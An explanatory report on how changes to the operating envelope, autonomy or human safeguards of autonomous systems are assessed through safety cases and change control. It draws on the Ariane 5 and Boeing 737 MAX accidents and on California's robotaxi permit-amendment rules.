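# Changes to the safety boundaries of autonomous systems

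## Operating envelopes, autonomy and change control

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that make decisions without direct human control. Examples include driverless taxis, flight-control software, some medical devices, some weapons, and AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Someone, usually a regulator or the builder's safety staff, approves each system for certain conditions and actions. Operators later want to run it in more places, let it do more, or remove the person who supervises it, and each of these changes raises the question of whether it is still safe enough. Engineers address that question through *change control*, the procedure by which they describe, assess, approve, test, introduce and monitor a change.

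Suppose a city has approved a small delivery robot for use on pavements during the day, with an attendant walking a few steps behind. The operator now wants to run it at night without an attendant. Nobody plans to change the robot or its software.

The robot's *operating envelope* is the set of conditions in which its makers have shown that it works and the city permits it to run. These conditions cover place, speed, weather, users and connected systems. Engineers of automated driving systems for road vehicles call the envelope they design for the *operational design domain* (ODD). The city has also granted the robot some *consequential autonomy*, the power to take actions with serious or hard-to-reverse effects, such as rolling off a kerb into traffic, without a person approving each one. The envelope, the autonomy and the safeguards that enforce both (here the attendant, a stop button and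 a digital map of permitted streets) make up the *safety boundary* that the approval depends on.

Running at night without an attendant is therefore a *boundary change*, meaning any change that moves the safety boundary, whether or not the software changes. The city will probably class it as a *major change*, which requires a new safety assessment and a new approval before it takes effect. For the assessment, the operator's engineers return to the robot's *safety case*, a structured argument that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment, and to the *assurance evidence* that supports it (tests, analyses and operating records). They trace the change through the safety case to find which claims and evidence it affects, a process called *impact analysis*.

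This report uses a working definition of consequential autonomy because no standard one seems to exist. The closest existing term is "autonomous capabilities", from the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). The guidance asks developers to define these capabilities separately from the domain in which the system operates. The term covers everything the system does by itself, however minor the consequences of a mistake.

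Cars have a better-known scale, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation) according to the roles of the human, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. From level 3 upward the system performs the whole driving task, but at level 3 a person must be ready to take over, while at level 4 the system must reach a safe state by itself. A level applies to the feature in use at the time and doesn't measure its operating envelope, so a shuttle on one campus loop and a taxi covering a city can both be level 4.

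### Three ways a boundary moves

The operator's plan combines two changes, running the robot in the dark and removing its attendant. These are worth assessing separately because they weaken different parts of the safety case.

Darkness changes the pavement robot's environment, just as a move to another town would. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022) makes recommendations, commissioned by the UK Department for Transport, for driverless shuttles of up to 20 mph. It distinguishes the ODD, which records what the designers intended, from the "target operating domain", the actual streets of a deployment, and from the vehicle's surroundings at a given moment, which may lie outside both. On this view, tests in Greenwich and Coventry could not justify approving a shuttle for a route in Milton Keynes on which it had never driven. HORIBA MIRA defends this strict rule on the practical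 grounds that roads vary too much for anyone to identify and test every layout.

A system's authority can grow while its surroundings stay the same. Suppose a robot stops at every kerb until an attendant presses a button to let it cross. The robot's software already judges gaps in the traffic, and the attendant only approves the crossing. If the operator switches the setting to "always allow", the same code runs on the same streets at the same hours, but the robot can now misjudge a gap and pull out in front of a cyclist without anyone having approved the crossing.

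Removing a safeguard or a human check can undermine a system's safety argument, even when it looks like a staffing decision. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office delivery robot that relies on a human operator to load its packages safely. If the office let any passer-by load the robot instead, every component would still match its specification, but the safety argument would depend on an operator who was no longer there. HORIBA MIRA warns that such operational changes may contradict assumptions that the manufacturer made and perhaps never wrote down. For example, the attendant removed from a pavement robot may have been wiping rain off its camera. HORIBA MIRA therefore wants manufacturers and operators to share change proposals even when only one of them is making a change.

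A boundary can also shift without anyone proposing a change. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a warning buzzer in the cabs of British trains. The safety argument assumes, perhaps only implicitly, that drivers heed the buzzer. If it sounds too often, drivers may start to cancel it by reflex, making that assumption false even though the train has not changed. For the pavement robot, the equivalents would be a new school or a glass-walled bus shelter on its route. Hawkins and colleagues use both kinds of detail to show how finely engineers must describe an envelope. "People" may be too coarse a category where children and adults differ in ways that matter for safety, and "wall" may be too coarse where some sensors, including lidar, cannot detect a translucent one.

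In such cases nobody submits a change request, so change control starts only if someone is looking for changes. For this reason, Kelly and McDermid recommend routine monitoring in service, and HORIBA MIRA proposes that operators use in-service data to check the assumptions in the safety case. If the data show a serious problem, the regulator could narrow the envelope, for example by forbidding operation after dusk, until the operator has fixed the problem.

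### What a safety case contains

Kelly and McDermid divide a safety case into requirements, argument, evidence and context. The requirements are stated as claims. For the robot, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe on daytime pavements with an attendant. The argument breaks this into smaller claims that the robot detects pedestrians in time to stop, that the attendant can halt it if detection fails, and that a collision at full speed would not cause serious injury. Evidence, such as camera trials and brake tests, supports these claims. The context contains the assumptions and definitions under which the claims are meant to be true, including the operating envelope.

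The safety case for an autonomous system also needs to address operation outside its defined context. Hawkins and colleagues split the top claim into one part for operation inside that context and one for operation outside it, because a machine may cross the boundary or hand control to a person there. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* similarly argues that an operational design domain (ODD) limits what a car's safety case has to cover, but that the case is complete only with an assurance that the car will not leave the ODD. For example, restricting a delivery robot to daytime use is of little help if it has no safe way to stop when the sun sets mid-delivery.

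Evidence supports a claim only under the conditions in which it was gathered, or under conditions that differ in ways known not to matter. Ten thousand correct detections in daylight don't show that a camera will work in the dark. An engineer needs separate evidence that it performs alike in both. People are tempted to skip this step with software because a copied program, unlike a copied bridge, is identical to the original. *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse* (Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid) attributes the difficulty of justifying reuse to the complex interactions in a typical software system. The standard example is the Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996 with guidance software carried over from Ariane 4.

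Safety engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with claims in boxes, evidence in circles beneath them and context attached at the side. Kelly and McDermid use the tree to work out how much of the argument a change affects. If an item of evidence fails, the failure affects the claims above it that relied on it. If an item of context changes, the change affects the claim it is attached to and everything below that claim, because the lower claims and their evidence inherit the context. The operating envelope is context for the top claim, so changing it puts every branch of the tree in question, at least until someone has checked.

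Kelly and McDermid's worked example, a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, shows the milder kind of damage to a safety argument. The system must respond within 5 seconds. Analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests took 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. They can no longer rely on the analysis, but the tests still show a response well within the limit, and the engineers can rerun the analysis on a corrected tool. If the plant had moved the same program to a slower processor, both results would have become doubtful because they applied to the old processor.

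### What becomes of old evidence

Jaradat and Graydon point out in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* that changes to a system's design, operation or environment can invalidate evidence. New data may contradict an existing claim. Evidence may also reflect old assumptions about how and where the system runs, so that it no longer supports the claim even though nobody has found an error in the evidence. Other evidence remains valid after the change. All three happen in the robot example, which uses invented figures.

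| Evidence from the daytime approval | What the change does to it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis assuming that an attendant reaches a stuck robot within ten seconds | There is no attendant | Now false |
| Camera trials of pedestrian detection in daylight | The results remain correct for daylight | True, but no support for a claim about night |
| Test showing that the stop button cuts the motor | The button works, with nobody beside it to press it | True, but no support for a claim that someone can halt the robot |
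| Collision energy: 40 kg at 1.5 metres per second, or 45 joules | Mass and top speed are the same at any hour | Still holds |
| Brake tests on dry paving | Dew and frost are commoner at night | Holds on dry nights only |

The camera trials deserve the most suspicion. An auditor who repeats them will get the same numbers and may approve them, even though the fault is in how those numbers are used to support the new claim. The false analysis is easier to catch because any reader will notice the missing attendant.

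Software can help with some of this sorting. Jaradat and Graydon propose tagging each piece of evidence with the versions of everything that went into it. If a test used version 1.0 of a system's design and the design is now at 1.1, a program would flag the test as out of date. They had not yet built or tried the tool when they described it, and it could miss this kind of boundary change. The robot's design has the same version number at night as during the day, so no flag would appear. Giving the operating envelope and the staffing rules version numbers too, and listing them among the inputs of every test, would fix this.

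Other methods err in the opposite direction, by marking too much as affected. Kelly and McDermid's rules for spreading damage are pessimistic by design, and leave an engineer to remove the items that a change does not affect, preferably with a written reason for each. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic literature review, found the same pessimism across existing approaches and found that companies still do the work by hand. A long list of suspect evidence therefore does not prove that the old evidence is worthless. For example, the collision energy in the table would be on such a list, but an engineer could remove it after a brief review.

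### Why boundary changes get a stricter review

Like any change, a change to the operating envelope can introduce a fault, but it can also expose a faultless system to hazards that nobody has examined. Hawkins and colleagues observe that if developers define the envelope poorly, the system may meet scenarios that they never considered and for which the safety case provides no assurance. Moving the envelope can have the same effect. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) extends the argument beyond vehicles. She argues that evaluating the risk of a general-purpose AI model is intractable without a defined envelope, because the model has too many possible uses, and therefore too many hazards, to work through.

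Khlaaf defines risk by the probability and the severity of a hazard, and a rough formula along those lines shows what each kind of boundary change does:

expected harm per hour = errors per hour × share of errors that nobody corrects in time × average harm of an uncorrected error

A new environment mostly raises the number of errors, losing a human check raises the share that goes uncorrected, and wider authority raises the harm that each uncorrected error does. Expected harm is the product of all three, so modest changes compound. For example, the robot might make one serious error per 100 hours by day, with the attendant catching nine in ten. At night it might make three per 100 hours, with a remote helper watching by video and catching one in ten. A reviewer who considered only the darkness would find that errors had tripled, but the uncorrected share has also risen ninefold, from 0.1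 to 0.9, so expected harm is 27 times what it was. If the robot is also allowed to cross roads on its own, and the average uncorrected error then does twice the harm, the factor is 54.

Even that calculation may underestimate the risk, because safeguards can fail together. Suppose the robot has three: software that detects pedestrians, a limiter that slows it in crowds, and the remote helper. If each fails once in 100 encounters, independently of the others, all three fail together once in a million. But all three depend on the same camera image, which requires enough light. If 1 percent of night-time encounters happen on stretches too dark for the camera, all three fail in at least 1 in 100 night-time encounters, ten thousand times the rate claimed in the safety case. Hawkins and colleagues expect a search for such common causes throughout development. Kelly and McDermid likewise advise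 supporting important claims with independent kinds of evidence, so that one wrong assumption cannot undermine all of the evidence.

Not every boundary change is major. Forbidding the robot to run in snow also moves the boundary, but inward, and will usually lower the risk, though a robot that must stop when snow begins needs somewhere safe to wait. HORIBA MIRA expects some changes to need a new safety report and fresh approval before they take effect, and others to go ahead under the company's own approved procedures. It thinks the manufacturer and regulator should ideally agree on how to distinguish the two kinds before the first approval, when neither yet has a particular change to defend or resist.

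## Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX: two accidents after a boundary changed

The European satellite launcher Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight in 1996, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. In each case engineers had moved a safety boundary. Ariane 5 used its predecessor's guidance software unchanged on a new trajectory, which changed the operating envelope. On the 737 MAX, Boeing gave an automatic function more power to push the aircraft's nose down, which increased the function's consequential autonomy. Neither system was AI, as both followed fixed rules that engineers had written. Investigators reconstructed the decisions behind both accidents in enough detail to ask how much of each accident came from the boundary change and how much from a separate design fault.

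### Unchanged software on a new rocket

Ariane 5 lifted off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The heads of the European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES immediately set up an independent inquiry (ESA, *Ariane 501*, 1996). The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board reported its findings in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

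Ariane 5 measured its own motion with an inertial reference unit, a box containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. The unit sent the rocket's attitude and velocity to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two identical units, one active and one on standby. Their design, and especially their software, was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

Before launch, each unit has to establish which way is down and which way is north. The software's alignment function does this by assuming that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. The designers of earlier Ariane rockets nevertheless let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, which on Ariane 4 happened 9 seconds before the end of the countdown. This let controllers restart a countdown halted in those last seconds without waiting 45 minutes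 or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have common software. The board presumed that engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

The alignment function calculated a number called horizontal bias, which is related to the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The program held this number in a 64-bit format with room for very large values, then converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The failure unfolded as follows, with times counted from the command to ignite the main engine:

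1. At 36.7 seconds, about 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias in the standby unit became too large for the 16-bit format. The program had no protection against this, so the conversion caused an error. The unit's specification required the processor to shut down after any such error, and it did.
2. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit, which ran the same program and sensed the same motion, shut down for the same reason. The main computer could not switch to the standby unit because that had already stopped.
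3. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern in place of flight data. The main computer processed the pattern as flight data and calculated that the rocket had turned sharply.
4. To correct this imaginary turn, the main computer swivelled the nozzles of the two boosters, and then that of the main engine, as far as they would go.
5. The rocket swung to an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow. At about 39 seconds, aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

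The alignment function was due to switch itself off about ten seconds after it brought down the rocket.

### The missing protection and the missing test

Programmers can protect a conversion by specifying what the program should do when a number does not fit. The engineers had looked for every operation that might cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They reasoned that these three values either had a physical limit or would stay well within the permitted range.

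This was correct for Ariane 4. The board found that the horizontal bias could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight, and that the margin was adequate. If horizontal bias rises in proportion to horizontal velocity, a rough calculation gives a value of about 6,500 for Ariane 4 at the moment in flight when Ariane 5 passed the limit of 32,767. In the ten seconds before the function switched off, Ariane 4's value would probably have stayed below half the limit.

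The engineers' conclusion was right, but they had little evidence for it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables, or had fully understood what values this one might take after lift-off. The source code did not directly state the reason for leaving it unprotected, and the quantity of project documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers. The margin depended on Ariane 4's trajectory, so a different trajectory could remove it without any change to the code.

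The board concluded that a ground test would have exposed the fault. No test bench can reproduce a rocket's acceleration, but engineers can feed a unit artificial accelerometer signals that match the predicted flight while a turntable rotates it. The supplier tested the units rigorously against environmental conditions, even beyond what Ariane 5 needed, but never tested one under Ariane 5's simulated countdown and trajectory. The specification didn't require this test because the project partners had agreed to leave out Ariane 5's trajectory data. After the accident, simulations with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

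Engineers had another chance to find the fault when they simulated complete flights to test the rocket's control system. They had planned to include the real inertial units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. They argued that the units had already passed their own qualification, that the test signals would be too imprecise, and that only a model could simulate equipment failures. The units were also hard to connect to the simulator, because it worked in steps of 6 milliseconds and they worked in steps of 1 millisecond. The board accepted that these arguments were technically valid but still thought the decision risky, because a system test should show that the equipment works in its new application, and earlier use on Ariane 4 could not show that.

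The board also criticised the unit's specification for leaving out the operating restrictions that resulted from the unit's design. If the specification had stated the highest horizontal velocity that the software could handle, anyone could have compared that limit with Ariane 5's planned trajectory. The board wanted to make it mandatory to declare such limits for every mission-critical device.

### How MCAS gained authority

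The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the crashes on faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

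The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function of the flight control computer, played a part in both crashes. A pilot raises or lowers an aircraft's nose with a control column, which moves flaps called elevators. These are hinged to the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail that can also tilt. Pilots normally tilt the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so they don't have to hold a steady force on the column. The MAX had new engines and a tendency to pitch up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by tilting the stabiliser to push the nose down without a pilot's command, which changed the force the pilot felt on the column.

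The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities, described this as a new use of the stabiliser that the regulations had never accounted for. The specialists thought a formal FAA analysis of it would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators.

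Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In revision D of the software requirements, Boeing therefore added low-speed values to the table that MCAS used. Air exerts less force on a tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to tilt further to have the same effect. According to published accounts, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees per activation in the original design and 2.5 degrees after the change. Aerodynamic force varies with the square of speed, so halving the speed would require about a fourfold increase.

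Extending MCAS to low speeds also removed a check. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the original version acted only when sensors showed both a high angle of attack and the high g-force of a tight turn. An aircraft slowing towards a stall in level flight experiences no unusual g-force, so the new version relied on the angle of attack alone. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS read only one at a time and did not compare it with the other.

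Both 737 MAX accidents involved a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, miscalibrated during an earlier repair, read about 21 degrees too high. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor began to give false readings shortly after take-off. MCAS reacted as if the aircraft were close to a stall and moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. When the pilots used their trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset and could push it down again.

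### A safety assessment that relied on the pilots

Aircraft engineers rate a possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation as major in normal flight and hazardous in the outer part of the flight envelope, which aircraft rarely enter. Boeing expected pilots to counter an activation, and Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the resulting lower rating let the company avoid more complex safety assessments.

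A hazardous failure may have a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing met this limit by multiplying the probability of a system failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed probability that the aircraft would be in the outer part of its flight envelope. This calculation allowed MCAS itself to fail as often as 1 time in 10,000. The review team objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for estimating risk. The accidents also suggest that the figure doesn't apply, because a false sensor reading can make MCAS act during an ordinary climb, which is part of every flight. Without that factor, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is a thousand times the limit.

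Boeing also made assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. FAA guidance told test pilots to allow for a delay before correcting a malfunction, often 1 second to recognise it and 3 seconds to react. According to the review team, manufacturers seemed to treat these 4 seconds as a prediction of how airline pilots would behave. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in 4 seconds it would move it about 1.1 degrees. Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome that.

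The extended version depended much more on how quickly the pilot reacted. At the same rate of 0.27 degrees per second, a 0.6-degree command ends after about 2 seconds, before the pilot has to do anything, while a 2.5-degree command takes about 9 seconds. If the pilot reacts in 4 seconds, the extension raises the error from 0.6 to 1.1 degrees. If the pilot takes 9 seconds or more, the error reaches 2.5 degrees. The flight tests covered far less than 2.5 degrees. For a separate rule on out-of-trim handling, Boeing had shown that the aircraft behaved acceptably with the stabiliser 0.6 units nose-down, a value calculated from 3 seconds of ordinary electric trim at 0.2 degrees per second.

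The review team found no study supporting the FAA's reaction times. The 3-second figure went back to at least 1968, when pilots watched their autopilots more closely. Test pilots also know which malfunction is coming, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for abnormal events that the pilots expected. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also described a 10-second test scenario involving a Boeing test pilot, with a "catastrophic" result. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee alleged that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reactions during the MAX's recertification after the accidents.

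Several things could slow a pilot's response. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor also sets off other cockpit warnings, which the review team thought could distract the crew from noticing the stabiliser. A pilot can cut the stabiliser's electric power, but must then turn a wheel by hand to restore the trim. The wheel becomes harder to turn the faster the aircraft flies and the further it is out of trim. According to Ethiopian investigators, the crew of flight 302 cut the power and then reported that manual trim was not working. The crew later restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

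Boeing had considered repeated activations and concluded that several were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to normal trim each time. But if the crew only partly corrects the trim, the error accumulates. If each activation moves the trim by 2.5 degrees and the crew reverses only 1.5, the aircraft is 3 degrees out of trim after three activations.

Boeing's last documented safety analysis of the MCAS software covered revision C, before the software was extended to low-speed flight. Boeing judged that the extension did not require a new assessment because high-speed flight was the critical case. The FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing never assessed MCAS against the FAA's rule on designing equipment for use by flight crews, and engineers designed no human-factors tests for the software.

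A separate Boeing study of combined failures missed the problem for another reason. It examined the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. Boeing had already classed that case as catastrophic, so it did not repeat the study after adding MCAS. But MCAS made a false reading from a single sensor much more dangerous, and the study did not cover that fault, which is far more likely than the combination. If each kind of fault occurred independently once in 100,000 flights, for example, the combination would occur about once in 10 billion.

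### What Boeing told the FAA

Different parts of the FAA knew different things about MCAS. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) compiled a timeline of the certification but made no recommendations. According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020), the FAA had not treated MCAS as an area of emphasis because Boeing presented it as a modification of the existing speed trim system. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reported that the inspector general found Boeing did not submit certification documents describing MCAS's greater ability to lower the nose.

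FAA test pilots knew about the low-speed extension of MCAS because they flew the aircraft in the last months of certification. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS in original 737* reports that the FAA engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment did not know about it. Without that knowledge, he recommended letting Boeing oversee the system's approval itself. A Boeing analysis that rated an angle-of-attack sensor failure as potentially catastrophic, but extremely unlikely, never reached the FAA.

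The FAA also agreed to take MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The Joint Authorities Technical Review dates the removal to early 2016, around the time of revision D. The FAA official who approved the removal told the inspector general's investigators that nobody had mentioned the changes to MCAS, according to Insurance Journal. The FAA board that decided on pilot training therefore didn't fully understand MCAS and couldn't judge what pilots needed to learn about it.

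The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to a unit within Boeing, a common practice among aviation regulators. That unit had about 1,500 staff, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated that too. The review team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, though it did not object to delegation itself.

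Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version of it. The review team disagreed because the two versions differed in important ways. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The senior Republicans on the House committee and its aviation subcommittee similarly said that the FAA had followed its process, but that some of the assumptions behind its decisions needed re-evaluation, according to their statement in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General’s Boeing 737*. After the inspector general's report, Boeing said it had cooperated fully with the review, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

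In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only one of the two who stood trial.

### Separating the boundary change from the design faults

One way to sort the causes is to ask, for each factor, whether the accident would still have happened without it. The answers below are inferences from the investigators' findings.

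| Factor | Kind of cause | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5's faster build-up of horizontal velocity | Boundary change | No overflow |
| Alignment function running after lift-off | Design fault already present on Ariane 4 | No overflow |
| Unprotected conversion | Design fault already present on Ariane 4 | Both units probably keep working |
| Processor shutdown after any error | Design fault already present on Ariane 4 | The units might have kept sending usable estimates |
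| Extension of MCAS to low speed, with larger movements | Boundary change | A false angle-of-attack reading in a normal climb probably does little or nothing |
| No comparison between the two sensors | Design fault, made worse by the extension | MCAS could have detected the disagreement and stayed off |
| Repeated activation | Design fault | The pilots have one movement to correct |
| Assumption that pilots respond within 4 seconds | Mistaken assumption, older than MCAS | Boeing would have needed stronger safeguards |

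Ariane 5 is the clearer case. Every design fault in the table was already on Ariane 4, where none had caused this failure. The faults led to the loss of Ariane 501 because the boundary had changed. Even so, the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the software. After engineers corrected these errors, Ariane 5 flew successfully for many years, so the new trajectory was not unsafe in itself.

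Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, disagreed with the board's emphasis on software. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), he argued that the real faults lay in system engineering, because the project had failed to capture the requirements of Ariane 5's new environment. Either a programmer protecting the conversion or a systems engineer putting the trajectory in the specification could have prevented the accident. Le Lann's explanation is more useful for change control because acting on it would also catch other faults that the new trajectory might expose.

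With the 737 MAX, the boundary change is harder to separate from the design. If Boeing had given MCAS a 2.5-degree limit and a single sensor from the beginning, the same accidents could have happened, which is a good reason not to blame the change alone. But the change helps explain why Boeing and the FAA missed the danger, since the last safety analysis described an earlier, weaker version of MCAS.

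The later repairs also suggest that the extension was not unsafe in itself. FAA (2022), the agency's summary of its MAX review, listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and MCAS's authority over the stabiliser as three separate safety issues. Boeing's revised software still allows MCAS to work at low speed, but it compares the two sensors, activates MCAS only once for each high angle-of-attack event, and limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser so that pilots can control the aircraft with the column alone.

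The two accidents show that a system can have a good record while containing faults that are harmless only within its old boundary. We can't use them to estimate how often boundary changes cause harm, because investigators rarely write long reports on changes that went well.

### The changed-product rule

Under the US changed-product rule, Boeing could apply to amend an existing approval instead of certifying the 737 MAX as an entirely new aircraft. In principle, the changed parts of a design and any parts the change affects must meet the latest safety standards. The manufacturer may use an older standard if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the part in question, or if meeting the latest standard would be impractical or add little to safety. A change so substantial that it requires a nearly complete new investigation needs a new approval.

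Under the rule, nobody needs to retest an unchanged door when an aircraft gets new engines. The House committee's staff counted the MAX as the 12th derivative of the original 737. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules in deciding that the MAX did not need a new approval. It found that the process worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with their cumulative effects and with interactions between systems and crews. FAA guidance on substantial changes focused on large structural alterations and did not count changes to software or to the crew's role.

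The angle-of-attack sensors show how the rule could miss a hazard. Boeing had not changed them from the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect how they worked, so they fell outside the review of changed and affected parts. But the sensors affected MCAS, and the same sensor fault now had a much worse consequence. The review team recommended that manufacturers examine the parts that affect a change as well as the parts it affects.

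The rule also left the FAA dependent on the manufacturer to point out important changes. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737* reported that a later audit by the Department of Transportation OIG, *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA had not focused on MCAS because Boeing had not identified it as significant. AVweb reported that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

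Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act on the flight controls without a crew command. The FAA may not delegate approval of critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. The act also directed the FAA to work towards a changed-product process that assesses each change in the context of the whole aircraft, as the review team had recommended.

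Congress also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew. The FAA had not certified the smallest and largest versions of the MAX by then. Congress exempted them so that they could keep the same cockpit alerts as the rest of the family, on condition that Boeing add safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet.

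## Robotaxis: which changes need a new approval

Under the aviation rule, Boeing and the FAA had to judge whether a change was significant. California instead gives companies that run robotaxis (taxis with no driver) a list of changes that need a new approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before being used on the road. Companies can usually make other changes without a new approval.

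The DMV finalised the current list on 28 April 2026 as part of a larger set of rules for autonomous vehicles. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the California Teamsters union has promised legal action against the rules and that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn them.

### The seven changes

A company needs a deployment permit to run autonomous vehicles on California's public roads outside a testing programme. Under section 228.12(b) of California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a permit holder must apply for an amendment if it wants to:

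1. change the vehicle's SAE automation level
2. operate on a different type of road
3. raise the maximum speed by more than 15 mph above the speed on the approved permit
4. operate in a different geographic area
5. remove a restricted condition, such as a ban on driving in snow or fog
6. add a different make or model of vehicle
7. change the days or hours of operation.

The application costs $3,275, and the company may not deploy vehicles with the change until the DMV approves it. All seven are therefore major changes.

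The earlier rule, *Section 228.10* of the California Code of Regulations (2018), listed only the first five. Adding vehicle models makes sense given the Ariane 5 failure. A company that installs its driving software in a heavier van keeps the same program but changes the braking distance, turning circle and sensor height.

Most of the list concerns the operating envelope, but the automation level affects how much the system can do without a human check. The list omits software updates and the staff who help vehicles remotely.

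### What the company must submit

An applicant has to describe an updated safety case, supported by data from road tests or simulation. The description must cover five areas:

- functional safety, which concerns malfunctions
- safety of the intended function, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera dazzled by low sun
- AI safety, which concerns risks peculiar to machine learning
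- cybersecurity
- operational safety.

The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews the safety case. Some companies objected that this went beyond industry definitions of a safety case, according to Inside Global Tech, but the DMV rejected the objection.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that companies need to describe how their evidence supports the safety case but don't have to submit all of it, because it may be highly technical and voluminous. A shorter submission could make important assumptions easier to notice, since Ariane 5's outside reviewers missed a crucial one in a mass of documents. But a summary can also omit such an assumption, and reviewers would then have to know what to ask for.

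The applicant must also have driven a minimum number of autonomous miles on public roads throughout the intended ODD.

| Vehicle | First deployment permit | Amendment | Miles allowed from other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most light vehicles | 50,000 | 25,000 | No provision |
| Low-speed vehicles | 10,000 | 10,000 | No provision |
| Heavy commercial vehicles | 500,000 with a test driver and 500,000 without | 250,000, with or without a test driver | First permit: up to 400,000 of each 500,000. Amendment: up to 200,000 |

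Inside Global Tech points out that a driverless light vehicle needs at least 100,000 test miles in total before its first commercial deployment, because the company must test it with a driver before testing it without one. To count miles from another state, a heavy-vehicle company must have driven them in the same or a comparable ODD and must submit the same reports that California requires for local testing. For an amendment, it must also drive 50,000 miles in California without a driver.

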